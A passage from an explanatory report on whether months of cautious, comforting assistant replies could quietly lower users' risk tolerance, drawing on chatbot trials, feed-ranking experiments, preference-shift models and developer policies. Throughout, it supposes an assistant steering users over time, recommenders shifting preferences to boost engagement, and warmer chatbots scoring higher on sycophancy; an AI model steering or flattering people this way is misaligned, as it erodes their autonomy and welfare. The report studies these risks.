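| Fang and colleagues, amount of use | 981 | 4 weeks | Heavier or lighter use, by choice | As above | Worse with heavier use |
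| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 | 12 months | More or less use, by choice | Loneliness, social connection | Depends on the measure |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182, then 439 | About 12 months | More or less intensive use, by choice | Well-being, time with others | Slightly worse with sustained use |

Many of these results could be true together. Suppose a daily personal conversation with any chatbot makes people 0.08 SD lonelier, however warm the chatbot is. A trial the size of the French one would probably detect that. Trials that compare one type of chatbot with another would show no difference, because everyone would be equally affected. The trials with students and with Replika would usually miss the effect too, because with about 100 people in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more.

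People who discussed emotional matters with Kirk and colleagues' chatbot for a month ended up with no worse emotional health than people who had one session. The estimated difference was 0.01 SD in favour of the month-long group, with a range from −0.04 to 0.07. This is still hard to reconcile with the French results unless the effects on mood and life satisfaction in France were tiny or the conversations differed in some way.

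Differences in how the British and French trials were run may well have affected their results. The British participants used a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes a day under close supervision and received weekly educational material about the topics they had discussed. The French participants could talk for as long as they liked with any tool. They also reported how happy and how depressed they had felt the day before, which picks up a passing low mood more readily than the British trial's combination of longer questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being.

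For any claim about months of exposure, it matters most whether people could choose how much to use the chatbot. In a trial that fixes use at ten minutes a day, nobody can go from asking one question a week to asking one before every decision. If harm comes mainly from escalating use, such trials will understate it. Surveys can follow people whose use escalates, but they will overstate the harm if people turn to chatbots because their lives are already getting worse. Fang and colleagues studied 981 people who sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 each per day. They detected no effect from the type of chatbot people were assigned, but heavier use by choice was associated with worse outcomes.

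## What research on recommender systems shows about long exposure

Social media feeds are the closest precedent for the steering argument. They reach the same people every day for years and adapt to what each person does, and no single post has to be harmful. A man whose feed keeps showing him people who lost their savings may become more pessimistic about investing than someone whose feed shows cooking, even if he never sees a false or offensive post.

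People also see feed items far more often than they consult assistants. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average participant with an unaltered feed viewed 267 items on a typical day. Ruth asked her assistant three relevant questions in six months. If small influences readily add up to lasting changes in people, feeds should be one of the easiest places to see this happen.

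### Induced preference shift

A recommender system can keep people engaged by finding what they already like or by making their tastes easier to satisfy. Engagement figures look equally good either way. An induced preference shift is a change in users' preferences that a particular recommender causes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate such shifts before a company releases a new system.

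They describe a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a matching list, x. One number in u might stand for how much she likes football, and its partner in x for how much the item is about football. Multiplying the pairs and adding up the results gives u · x, the value she gets from the item. The method then has four steps:

1. Collect records of what an existing recommender offered each user and what the user picked.
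2. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices. Here, the chance of picking an item rises with e^(β · u · x), where a higher β means more predictable choices.
3. Train a neural network to infer each user's current preferences from her history, so that the rule reproduces the choices she made.
4. Let the new recommender offer items to the modelled user, simulate her choice, add it to her history and repeat.

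The result is a forecast of how her preferences would change under the new system. People's tastes change anyway, so Carroll and colleagues compare the forecast with "safe" preferences. One version is simply the preferences she started with. Another is the set she would have developed with a recommender that offered items at random, which approximates having no recommender at all. The distance from either is

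D = Σ (u · x − u_safe · x)

added up over all the items she picked. A large D means that she came to value things she would not otherwise have valued. For Ruth, the counterpart of the random recommender would be an assistant that chose at random among the acceptable replies. The induced shift would be the difference between her hesitancy in June and what it would have been after six months with that assistant.

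Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. The table shows the total value of the items these users picked, measured against three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences users developed | Preferences they started with | Preferences after random offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
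| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but the items users picked had about zero value by their original standards. It had moved users toward preferences that made their choices more predictable. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement moved them the same way, but less far. The penalty cut engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both sets of safe preferences.

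An assistant tuned on ratings of single replies resembles the recommender that maximises immediate engagement, so by analogy its short horizon would only partly protect users from being changed. Rewarding an assistant for bringing people back over several months would give it a stronger incentive to change them. But Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain from shifting preferences, and they caution that real settings may differ. They also noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

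### Three months with a different feed

Around the 2020 US election, academics and Meta ran the largest experiments on real feeds, using Meta's platforms Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some consenting users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the platforms' own ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Over three months, their positions on issues, political knowledge and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other) did not change significantly.

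Nyhan and colleagues made a narrower change in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. From late September to late December, they reduced the share of content that randomly chosen users saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% to 36%. These users did not differ detectably from the others on eight measures of political attitudes. The estimates were precise enough to rule out differences of 0.12 SD or more.

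The change removed about 50 like-minded posts a day, or roughly 2,000 by the first survey after the election. If each post would have shifted a user by 0.0001 SD and none of the effect had faded, the groups would have been 0.2 SD apart. The average effect must therefore be smaller, or much of it must fade. One reason may be that politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. Users also partly resisted the change by reacting more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

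*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on much shorter exposure, with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site built to resemble YouTube, and watched for 23 minutes on average. After each video, the site recommended four more. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just seen, and for others, two did.

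The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Most differences in attitude were indistinguishable from zero, and the largest exception was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the escalation made no detectable difference.

One result resembles the feedback loop that could strengthen an assistant's influence. People with moderate views started with either a conservative or a liberal video, assigned at random. When recommendations were slanted, those who started with a conservative video later chose far fewer liberal ones. When recommendations were balanced, the first video made no clear difference to later choices. The slant probably prolonged the first video's influence by changing which videos people were offered. Similarly,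 an assistant that answered Ruth's first hesitant question with only cautious options could shape her next question without changing her attitude to risk.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook experiments tested the effect of taking exposure away from people who had often used the platform for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when exposure begins. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before.

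Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off had no detectable effect. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction, and precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the first effect.

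The difference seems to come partly from the accounts people followed. Among those who had used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The switchers' chronological feeds would then have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts, so they still saw posts from many of them.

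The accounts a person follows can prolong an influence without any change in the person's disposition, as the efficient light bulbs did in the electricity trials. If an assistant's influence on Ruth lasted in a similar way, for instance because she had let a friendship lapse, taking a break from the assistant would not be enough to undo it, but phoning the friend might be.

The experiment does not establish whether the effect is hard to reverse, because the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They compared the 24% who had chosen the chronological feed with the 76% who had not. Those who had chosen it were slightly older, better educated and more active on X. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the researchers could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

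Partisanship, affective polarization and well-being did not change detectably. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that political identities may take longer to shift than opinions on current issues. But political identities might not have shifted however long the experiment lasted.

### Habit and self-control

Researchers have found clearer signs that social media has a lasting influence on how much people use it than on what they think. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) separates two reasons why people might use social media more than they would like. One is habit formation, where using an app today makes them want it more tomorrow. The other is a lack of self-control, where they use it more today than they would have chosen in advance.

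About 2,000 US adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of six tempting apps and services, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, over three weeks. To measure self-control, they let an independently chosen group set daily time limits that were hard to override.

The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after it ended, people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than those without the bonus, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less, so the habit had apparently weakened somewhat. The fall from 19 to 12 minutes implies that the effect shrank by about 2% a day. At that rate, almost none of it would remain after six months.

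People who could set time limits used the apps 22 minutes less per day over twelve weeks. They had no financial reason to set limits, yet 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. This suggests they had been using the apps more than they wanted to.

Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to estimate how habit formation and self-control problems interact over a longer period. Without habit formation, removing self-control problems would cut use by about 22 minutes a day. With habit formation, the reduction would be 48 minutes, or 31% of use, because using more now also increases the desire to use more later. This is a cumulative effect in the strict sense, but its size depends on the model's assumptions, including how habits fade. The results may also not generalize, because the participants had volunteered and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus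 pandemic.

Knowing about a habit did not help people much. Participants correctly predicted that the payment would reduce their use even after it ended. Cutting down in the three weeks before it began would have made the later reduction easier, but they cut down only about 12% as much as the model predicts for people who fully account for habits. Ruth might likewise realise that each postponement makes the next one easier and still postpone.

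These results apply more directly to how often people consult an assistant than to how much risk they accept. Daniel, who asks an assistant about everything, may have this kind of habit. Some courts are also holding companies responsible for such habits. Brookings (2026) reports that a March 2026 decision found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

### Whether three months is long enough

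A three-month null result is more informative if the influence fades quickly. Suppose years of like-minded posts had shifted an average Facebook user by 0.5 SD and the shift had levelled off. In the simple accumulation model, removing a third of those posts would eventually remove a third of the shift, or about 0.17 SD. The table shows how much of that 0.17 SD would have disappeared by the end of the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues.

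| Share of the shift that fades each day | Fall after 91 days | More than 0.12 SD? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 SD | Yes |
| 1% | 0.10 SD | No |
| 0.1% | 0.01 SD | No |

The results rule out the scenario in the first row. They also make the second unlikely, since seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. But the scenario in the last row would have looked like no effect, because a short break reveals little of an influence that fades slowly.

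Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture effects that build up over years. When they checked, they found no sign that the change affected people differently depending on how long they had been on Facebook. The two-week break from AI assistants, by contrast, helped people with older ChatGPT accounts more, but neither comparison is strong evidence.

A longer experiment gives some indication of whether effects keep growing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative rankings promoted or added constructive posts or reliable news, among other things. Together they reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. They had no detectable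 effect on well-being.

Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found an effect after a much shorter time. According to The Decoder, they ran an experiment with 1,256 users on X, filtering hostile and antidemocratic posts out of some people's feeds and amplifying them in others'. Hostility toward the opposing party fell when the posts were filtered out and rose when they were amplified.

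Stray and colleagues report that the shift in that experiment was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale after ten days, compared with 1.5 points in their own. If such effects grew steadily, the shift should be far larger after several months. The comparison is loose, because the experiments changed different content and the longer one affected only desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Still, the results fit an effect that levels off early better than one that keeps growing.

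Stray and colleagues argue that they probably measured the final level, because users adjust to a changed feed in about three months. That figure comes from industry experience with algorithm changes, and a disposition might adjust more slowly. The section "How to design a study that could detect a slow effect" covers commercial experiments that tracked users for longer.

### From feeds to assistants

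Li and colleagues, whose "trajectory neglect" argument draws on social media, give three reasons why cumulative harms would be hard to see. No dramatic event draws attention to them, the system's influence is hard to separate from other causes in a person's life, and measuring gradual change requires difficult decisions about what to track and for how long. These reasons explain how a harm could go unnoticed, but they would apply equally if there were no harm.

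Li and colleagues also suggest that assistants could influence users more strongly than feeds do because the feedback loop between user and system is tighter. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, whereas an assistant can write a reply to the user's latest objection. An assistant can also infer a user's worries from what the user says, while a feed has to rely on signals such as clicks and viewing time. If the assistant has memory, it can bring those worries into a conversation about something else months later. Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis and do not estimate how much stronger the influence would be.

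Feed experiments might understate an assistant's potential influence for other reasons too. A feed shows posts from many people, whose influences may cancel out, while one assistant may influence users in the same direction in every conversation. People also ask assistants about decisions they are about to make, when advice can matter most. But most people have such conversations far less often than they see posts.

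Small average effects could also hide larger ones in some people. Li and colleagues cite research in which the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents and negative for others. In the X experiment, the shift in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. But Nyhan and colleagues tested 272 differences within subgroups of Facebook users and found none statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, though they could have missed a very small vulnerable group.

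None of these experiments reports a measure of risk tolerance, and political attitudes are an imperfect substitute. They may be unusually hard to change during an election, when people hear about politics from many other sources. Ruth probably hears much less about whether to apply for a particular job, so a few replies from an assistant could influence her more. But the political posts were about the attitudes that the researchers measured, whereas advice about a job and a course would change Ruth's risk tolerance only if it affected how she responds to risk in general.

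The closest parallel to that difference comes from X, where users' opinions on current issues shifted within seven weeks but their partisanship did not. A belief that new jobs usually go wrong is more like an opinion on a current issue, and risk tolerance, which changes little over six months, is more like partisanship. If the parallel holds, months of cautious replies would be more likely to make Ruth pessimistic about new jobs than to make her refuse a risk whose odds she already knows.

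## When a change in the user counts as harm

Suppose a year of cautious replies lowered Ruth's risk tolerance by half a standard deviation, which would take an average person to about the 31st percentile. Ruth is very good at her work and could probably have had a more senior job, but she has stopped applying.

Tom, a hypothetical compulsive gambler, used the same assistant for the same year. He asked it about bets most evenings, and it often suggested not betting that night, since there would be other matches. His risk tolerance also fell by half a standard deviation. He now bets about once a month and has started to pay off his debts.

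Their questionnaires would show identical changes, yet most people would be pleased for Tom and worried about Ruth. Testing the fifth premise, that the change leaves the user worse off, therefore requires a standard for judging changes as well as a way to measure them. The table applies four possible standards to the two cases.

| Standard | What counts as harm | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Any move away from where the person started | Harmed | Harmed |
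| Life without the assistant | Any move away from where the person would otherwise have been | Harmed, if the assistant caused the change | Harmed, if the assistant caused the change |
| Endorsement on reflection | A change the person rejects after thinking it over | Probably not harmed | Depends on what she thinks of it |
| Objective welfare | A change that worsens the person's health, finances, relationships and so on | Not harmed | Probably harmed |

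### Staying the same

Judging people against their starting point is simple, but it makes Tom's recovery a harm. It would also rule out much of what people want from a good teacher or friend.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change who they are. Becoming a parent is a common example. An assistant that anchored people to their current values might keep them from such experiences. Ruth, for instance, may not be able to tell from her current job whether she would come to love running a laboratory.

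Their mathematical model shows how an assistant could hold someone back merely by trying to match her. The assistant keeps an estimate, M, of the user's values, V. At each step, it moves M a fraction λ of the way toward V, while its influence pulls V a fraction α of the way back toward M. The user's own experience pulls V a fraction w of the way toward E, the values that would best suit her circumstances. If E moves at a steady speed v, and one leaves out friends and random variation, the equations imply that her values end up trailing her circumstances by

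E − V = (v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

Without the assistant, the gap would be v / w. With α at 10% and λ at 5%, the gap is three times as large. The user may not notice, because in this model people keep using an assistant that agrees with them even when both are wrong about the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

The model includes no data from real users, and it makes the debatable assumption that each environment has a best set of values. But it shows that freezing someone's preferences is itself a way of influencing them.

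### Life without the assistant

Suppose Ruth would have become 0.2 SD more cautious anyway, because she took on a mortgage. The assistant would then account for only 0.3 SD of the change. Blaming the assistant requires this comparison, which resembles the one researchers use for preference shifts caused by recommender systems.

But influence is not the same as harm, and the assistant influenced Tom too. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention helps limit manipulation but is inadequate for cases such as addiction, where the existing path is the problem.

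The result also depends on what would have replaced the assistant. Tom might have had nobody to talk to, or he might have seen a counsellor who helped him stop completely. *Constructive Alignment* lets the comparison vary with the setting and suggests a human tutor as a possible baseline in education.

Carroll and colleagues later proposed a stricter rule, which accepts only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might hold. Under this rule, the assistant could not have helped Tom, because almost anything that curbed his betting would have been worse than doing nothing by the values he held while he was gambling. *Constructive Alignment* objects more generally that such a rule would often recommend inaction.

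### Endorsement on reflection

Tom is glad that he bets less, but he might have said the opposite in the middle of a match, so this standard relies on what people think after reflection. *Constructive Alignment* includes a version in which an assistant's behaviour is unacceptable if the person, looking back at the end of a set period, would strongly prefer a different course that had been readily available.

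The main objection is that the assistant may have shaped the preferences the person uses to judge the change in hindsight. In December, Ruth may sincerely say that ambition was making her miserable and that she is happier without it. She may have learned something about herself, or a year of nudges toward comfort may have taught her to see it that way. The more thoroughly an assistant changed someone's values, the more likely that person would be to approve of the change.

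It also matters when Ruth judges her choices, since she could endorse them at 35 and regret them at 60. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose view Tomašev and colleagues also summarise, argues that people whose values change should give weight to the values of their past, present and expected future selves. Suppose that in January Ruth rates a senior post 8 out of 10 and her present job 5, while in December she rates them 4 and 7. If both sets of ratings count equally, each job averages 6, so giving January's ratings any more weight favours applying for the senior post, and giving December's more favours staying.

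Pettigrew's approach prevents Ruth's latest preferences from deciding everything, but someone still has to choose how much weight each of her selves gets. An assistant that made her more timid would also change the values of her future selves, which are among the values being weighed.

*Constructive Alignment* separately requires that an assistant not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. Checking Ruth's beliefs would help if she is content with her present job only because she thinks new jobs usually go wrong, since accurate figures might change her mind. But if she already knows the figures and still prefers her present job, checking her beliefs won't show whether the preference is really her own.

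### Objective welfare

Judging people by how their lives are going gives the verdicts most people would expect. Tom is better off because he has less debt, and Ruth is worse off because she has a lower salary and fewer prospects than she could have had. An assistant also can't pass this test just by persuading users that they are fine.

But somebody has to decide what belongs on the list and how much each item counts. Perhaps Ruth's current job leaves her evenings free to look after her father. Average results don't settle her case either. People in Levitt's coin-toss experiment generally seemed to benefit from quitting their jobs, but Ruth may differ from them.

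When it is unclear what someone wants, *Constructive Alignment* recommends preserving her ability to shape her own future. For Ruth, the assistant could mention the closing date and offer to start a draft while she thinks. The advice is harder to apply to Tom. Blocking himself from betting sites would remove options tonight but leave him with money for other things next month, so applying the advice would require deciding which options matter more.

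The standards are more useful together than separately. Comparing Ruth with how she would have been without the assistant shows whether it changed her, while her considered opinion and her circumstances help us judge whether the change was bad. If the assistant made her more cautious, her life went worse and she regrets it, the case for calling the change harm is strong. If she is content, reasonable people could disagree about whether it was harm, even with perfect data on her risk tolerance.

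### A cap and a budget

A developer could try to avoid these disputes by limiting how far an assistant changes people in any direction. *Constructive Alignment* calls this "bounded influence" and expresses it as

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π0[θ_t])

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

Here θ_t stands for the person's preferences at step t, and E for their expected value. π is the assistant's behavior, and π0 is the baseline, such as minimal intervention. d measures the distance between the expected preferences under π and π0, so Δ(t) is the gap the assistant has created by step t. The cap, δ_max, limits the gap at each step, and the budget, B, limits the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

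Suppose each step is a month, the cap is 0.10 SD and the budget is 0.60. In a milder version of Ruth's case, the assistant makes her 0.02 SD more cautious each month for five months, after which the gap stays the same.

| Month | Gap from the baseline (SD) | Budget used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The assistant never exceeds the cap, but it uses up the budget in month eight and breaks the limit in month nine. The budget keeps running down after Ruth stops changing in month five because the formula adds the size of the gap every month, whether or not the gap has grown. This makes some sense if a lasting change is worse than a brief one. It also means that even a permanent gap of 0.01 SD would use up the budget in five years, so the limit has to suit the length of the period.

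*Constructive Alignment* presents the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap. It would allow a sudden jump to 0.10 SD in the first month but not a slow drift past 0.10 SD. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the gap changes from one month to the next.

The formula also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If Tom's risk tolerance fell steadily by 0.5 SD over the year, and would otherwise have stayed the same, he would pass the cap in the third month of his recovery. A developer could avoid this by comparing the assistant with a gambling counsellor, but that would mean deciding in advance that Tom ought to gamble less. Bounded influence therefore still depends on a judgement about what is good for him.

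It is also unclear who could measure the shift. Nobody can observe what Ruth would have been like without the assistant, and questionnaires are too imprecise to help in an individual case. Self-descriptions of risk preference have an average reliability of 0.61, as reported earlier, so the typical error in one person's score is about 0.62 SD, roughly six times the cap in the example. Comparing large groups would show only the average difference, which could hide opposite changes in different users.

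The developer has the conversations and could vary the replies at random, but it would be judging its own product. To enforce a budget for each user, it would also need a detailed record of her preferences and how its replies change them, the same record it would need to steer her more effectively. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits as open research questions, so for now it is more useful for showing what a rule would have to specify than as a rule a developer could apply.

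### What developers say they aim for

Developers' published policies mostly judge such changes by whether users would endorse them and by users' long-term welfare. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to provide that support while showing that it cares about them having other sources.

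Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. The company warns against paternalism and treats excessive caution as a risk. These aims fit Ruth's case well but don't settle it, because a trusted friend might have told her either to apply or to rest, and the endorsement test has the weakness already described.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* said that the assistant must not undermine a user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and that developers and users could not override this rule. It also said the assistant should help users build tools for handling life and should not make their decisions for them. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend. In the approved reply, the assistant says that only she can decide and asks when her feelings began to change,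 while in the rejected reply it tells her to leave.

The approved reply leaves the decision to her, but it may still favour staying, since that is what happens if she does nothing. OpenAI recognised a similar problem with controversial topics when it said that refusing to discuss something "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", but it did not apply the point to personal decisions.

The same document prohibited the assistant from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Ruth's assistant had no agenda, so it might steer her without breaking that rule. The mental health guidance against unrealistic reassurance was closer to her case, but nothing the assistant told Ruth was unrealistic.

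OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) presents a Model Spec reorganised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This aim is more demanding than leaving decisions to the user, because it concerns what she will be able to do later.

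In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. Ruth's case would be difficult because each of the assistant's replies was acceptable.

Stated aims are also weak evidence of what assistants do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates the company's aim to optimise replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It also acknowledges that OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. The company tests the models on a small number of representative scenarios, which would probably miss a slight tendency that matters only after months of use.

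### The case for comfort

Many people, including Tom, would benefit from more caution or reassurance than they get. OpenAI gives another example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to universal truths and wants to fly to Iceland the next day. OpenAI approves a reply that suggests resting and talking to someone, and rejects one that finds cheap flights. The cautious reply is clearly better in this case.

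Comfort can also help anxious people do more, as the research on couples and independence suggested. And some people are right to avoid a difficulty. If Ruth were working double shifts and caring for her father, deferring the statistics course might be the right decision.

An assistant that pushed everyone toward the harder option would also be steering them. Suppose 100 people are in Ruth's position, and 60 would be better off applying for the job while 40 would be better off waiting. Urging everyone to apply would be bad advice for 40 of them. That is better on average than urging everyone to wait, which would be bad advice for 60, but both approaches ignore the differences between people's cases.

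One way to choose a direction is to use people's own stated goals. Ruth enrolled in the course to learn statistics. When she failed the first assignment, the assistant could have told her what deferring would involve and what she would need to do to pass the next one. If she still chose to defer, she would have done so knowing both options.

Stated goals can conflict, however. Tom might ask the assistant one calm Sunday to talk him out of every bet, then tell it the following Saturday to forget that and find him the best odds. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a user's later instruction generally replaced an earlier one that it contradicted, so on a literal reading the assistant should have found the odds. Concern for Tom's long-term welfare would favour his Sunday request, but acting on it would mean overruling him about his own money.

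## How to design a study that could detect a slow effect

Ruth's caution counts as harm done by the assistant only if the assistant caused it. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months and test whether the assistant's influence grew with exposure. They would also need thousands of participants, because the effect may be no larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Six designs

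| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to assistants that differ only in their lean toward comfort | Whether the lean itself changes people | It is hard to alter one trait of an assistant without altering others |
| Encouragement to use or not use an assistant | The effect of ordinary use on people who respond to encouragement | Many people ignore the encouragement |
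| Deactivation | What changes when established users stop | Only people willing to stop take part, usually for a few weeks |
| Long-running holdout group | Effects over years | Only the provider can create one |
| Staggered model updates | The effect of getting a new model earlier | An update changes many things at once |
| Panel survey | Whether a person changes when her own use changes | Something else may have changed at the same time |

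Only the first design isolates an assistant's lean toward comfort from everything else it does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots, comes closest to this design. Kirk and colleagues first had 297 people rate the versions, which confirmed that warmth rose steadily with the dose while the replies stayed coherent. But the model's score on sycophancy tests also rose, from 37% at the coldest setting they tried to 89% at the warmest. An assistant that leans toward comfort would probably be warmer and more agreeable too, so researchers would have to check for both.

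Encouragement is more realistic, but it dilutes the effect. Suppose it raises the share of people who ask an assistant about personal decisions from 40% to 60%, and the encouraged group ends up 0.02 SD more cautious. The encouragement persuaded one person in five, so, as with Levitt's coin tosses, the effect on those people is 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.10 SD. But the trial has to be large enough to detect 0.02 SD, which takes 25 times as many people as detecting 0.10 SD.

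A deactivation experiment removes help with spreadsheets along with advice about careers, so it can't show which of them mattered. Some participants also use AI when they are supposed to stop. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of those who finished a two-week break from AI had fully complied, compared with 92% of those who had to stop for only a day.

A holdout group is a small random share of users from whom a company withholds a feature for a long time. Facebook has kept one since 2013, in which 0.5% of users see almost no ads. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 people inside and outside that group in 2022. They asked participants whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a stated sum, and selected 2% of the answers to carry out for real.

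The median user wanted $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference well within the range of chance. The survey could reliably have detected a gap of about $3.18. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so usage records alone would have given a different impression from the valuations. The survey reached only people who still used Facebook, but Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in their slides that the two groups had been members for similar lengths of time, which suggests ads had not driven many more people away.

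An AI provider could give a small share of users an assistant without the lean being studied for several years, and survey them alongside everyone else. It would have to keep updating both versions, because few people would stay with a model from 2026 until 2029.

Model updates can create a temporary holdout group. If a provider gives a new model to a random half of its users in March and to the rest in June, it can compare the two groups for three months. If everyone gets the model at once, researchers can only compare behaviour before and after. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) warns that marketing, media coverage and seasonal demand confound such comparisons. It proposes using differences in how much users benefit from an update, since a new model may improve a lot at coding but only a little at writing.

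If an update made an assistant's career advice more cautious but left its coding help alone, researchers could compare changes in people who mostly ask it about careors with changes in people who mostly use it for coding. They would have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful.

Panel surveys can at least compare people with themselves instead of with each other. Suppose Ruth usually asks an assistant for advice twice a month and Daniel asks forty times. A simple analysis would compare Ruth with Daniel, while a within-person analysis would compare a month when Ruth asked six times with her usual months, and do the same for Daniel. Traits that stay constant, such as temperament, can't explain the differences between those months.

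Within-person analysis subtracts each person's average, but a bad month at work could still make someone both more hesitant and more likely to ask for advice. The subtraction can also remove the effect the study is meant to find. If two years of heavy use have slowly made someone more hesitant, much of that change is now part of their average. The method is better suited to influences that come and go within a few weeks.

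### Learned ad blindness at Google

People who see poor ads on a search page gradually click on ads less, a change known as ad blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured it.

Suppose page B shows more ads than page A. People who get page B will click differently on the first day because the page is different. Any learned change is much smaller than this direct effect, which also varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for this variation statistically, so they changed the experiment.

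1. Give everyone page A for a while, to check that the two groups behave alike.
2. Give one group page B for several months while the other keeps page A.
3. Give everyone page A again. Both groups now see the same thing, so any remaining difference must come from what they saw before.

The drawback is that the results arrive only after the treatment ends. To follow the change as it happened, the team added another group. Each day they drew a new random sample of users from a large pool, showed them page B for that day only, and compared them with the people who had been seeing page B for weeks. Both groups saw the same page on the same day and differed only in how long they had been seeing it.

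Across ten changes to the ads, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level and then settled. The curves fitted

y = L · (1 − e^(−rt))

where y is the learned change after time t, L is the level at which it settles and r is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. The simple model of accumulation produces the same shape when a constant share of the influence fades.

Most of these studies lasted about three months. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) used their results to build a model that predicts long-term changes from short-term measures, chiefly ad quality. As a result, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search page. A developer could use a similar model for assistants to estimate the long-run effect of a comfort nudge from a short test, but building it would first require many long studies.

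Google tracked browsers by their cookies, which users can delete, so the long-exposure groups contained only browsers whose cookies had survived. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this selection explains the results, because it would not account for how well ad quality predicted them.

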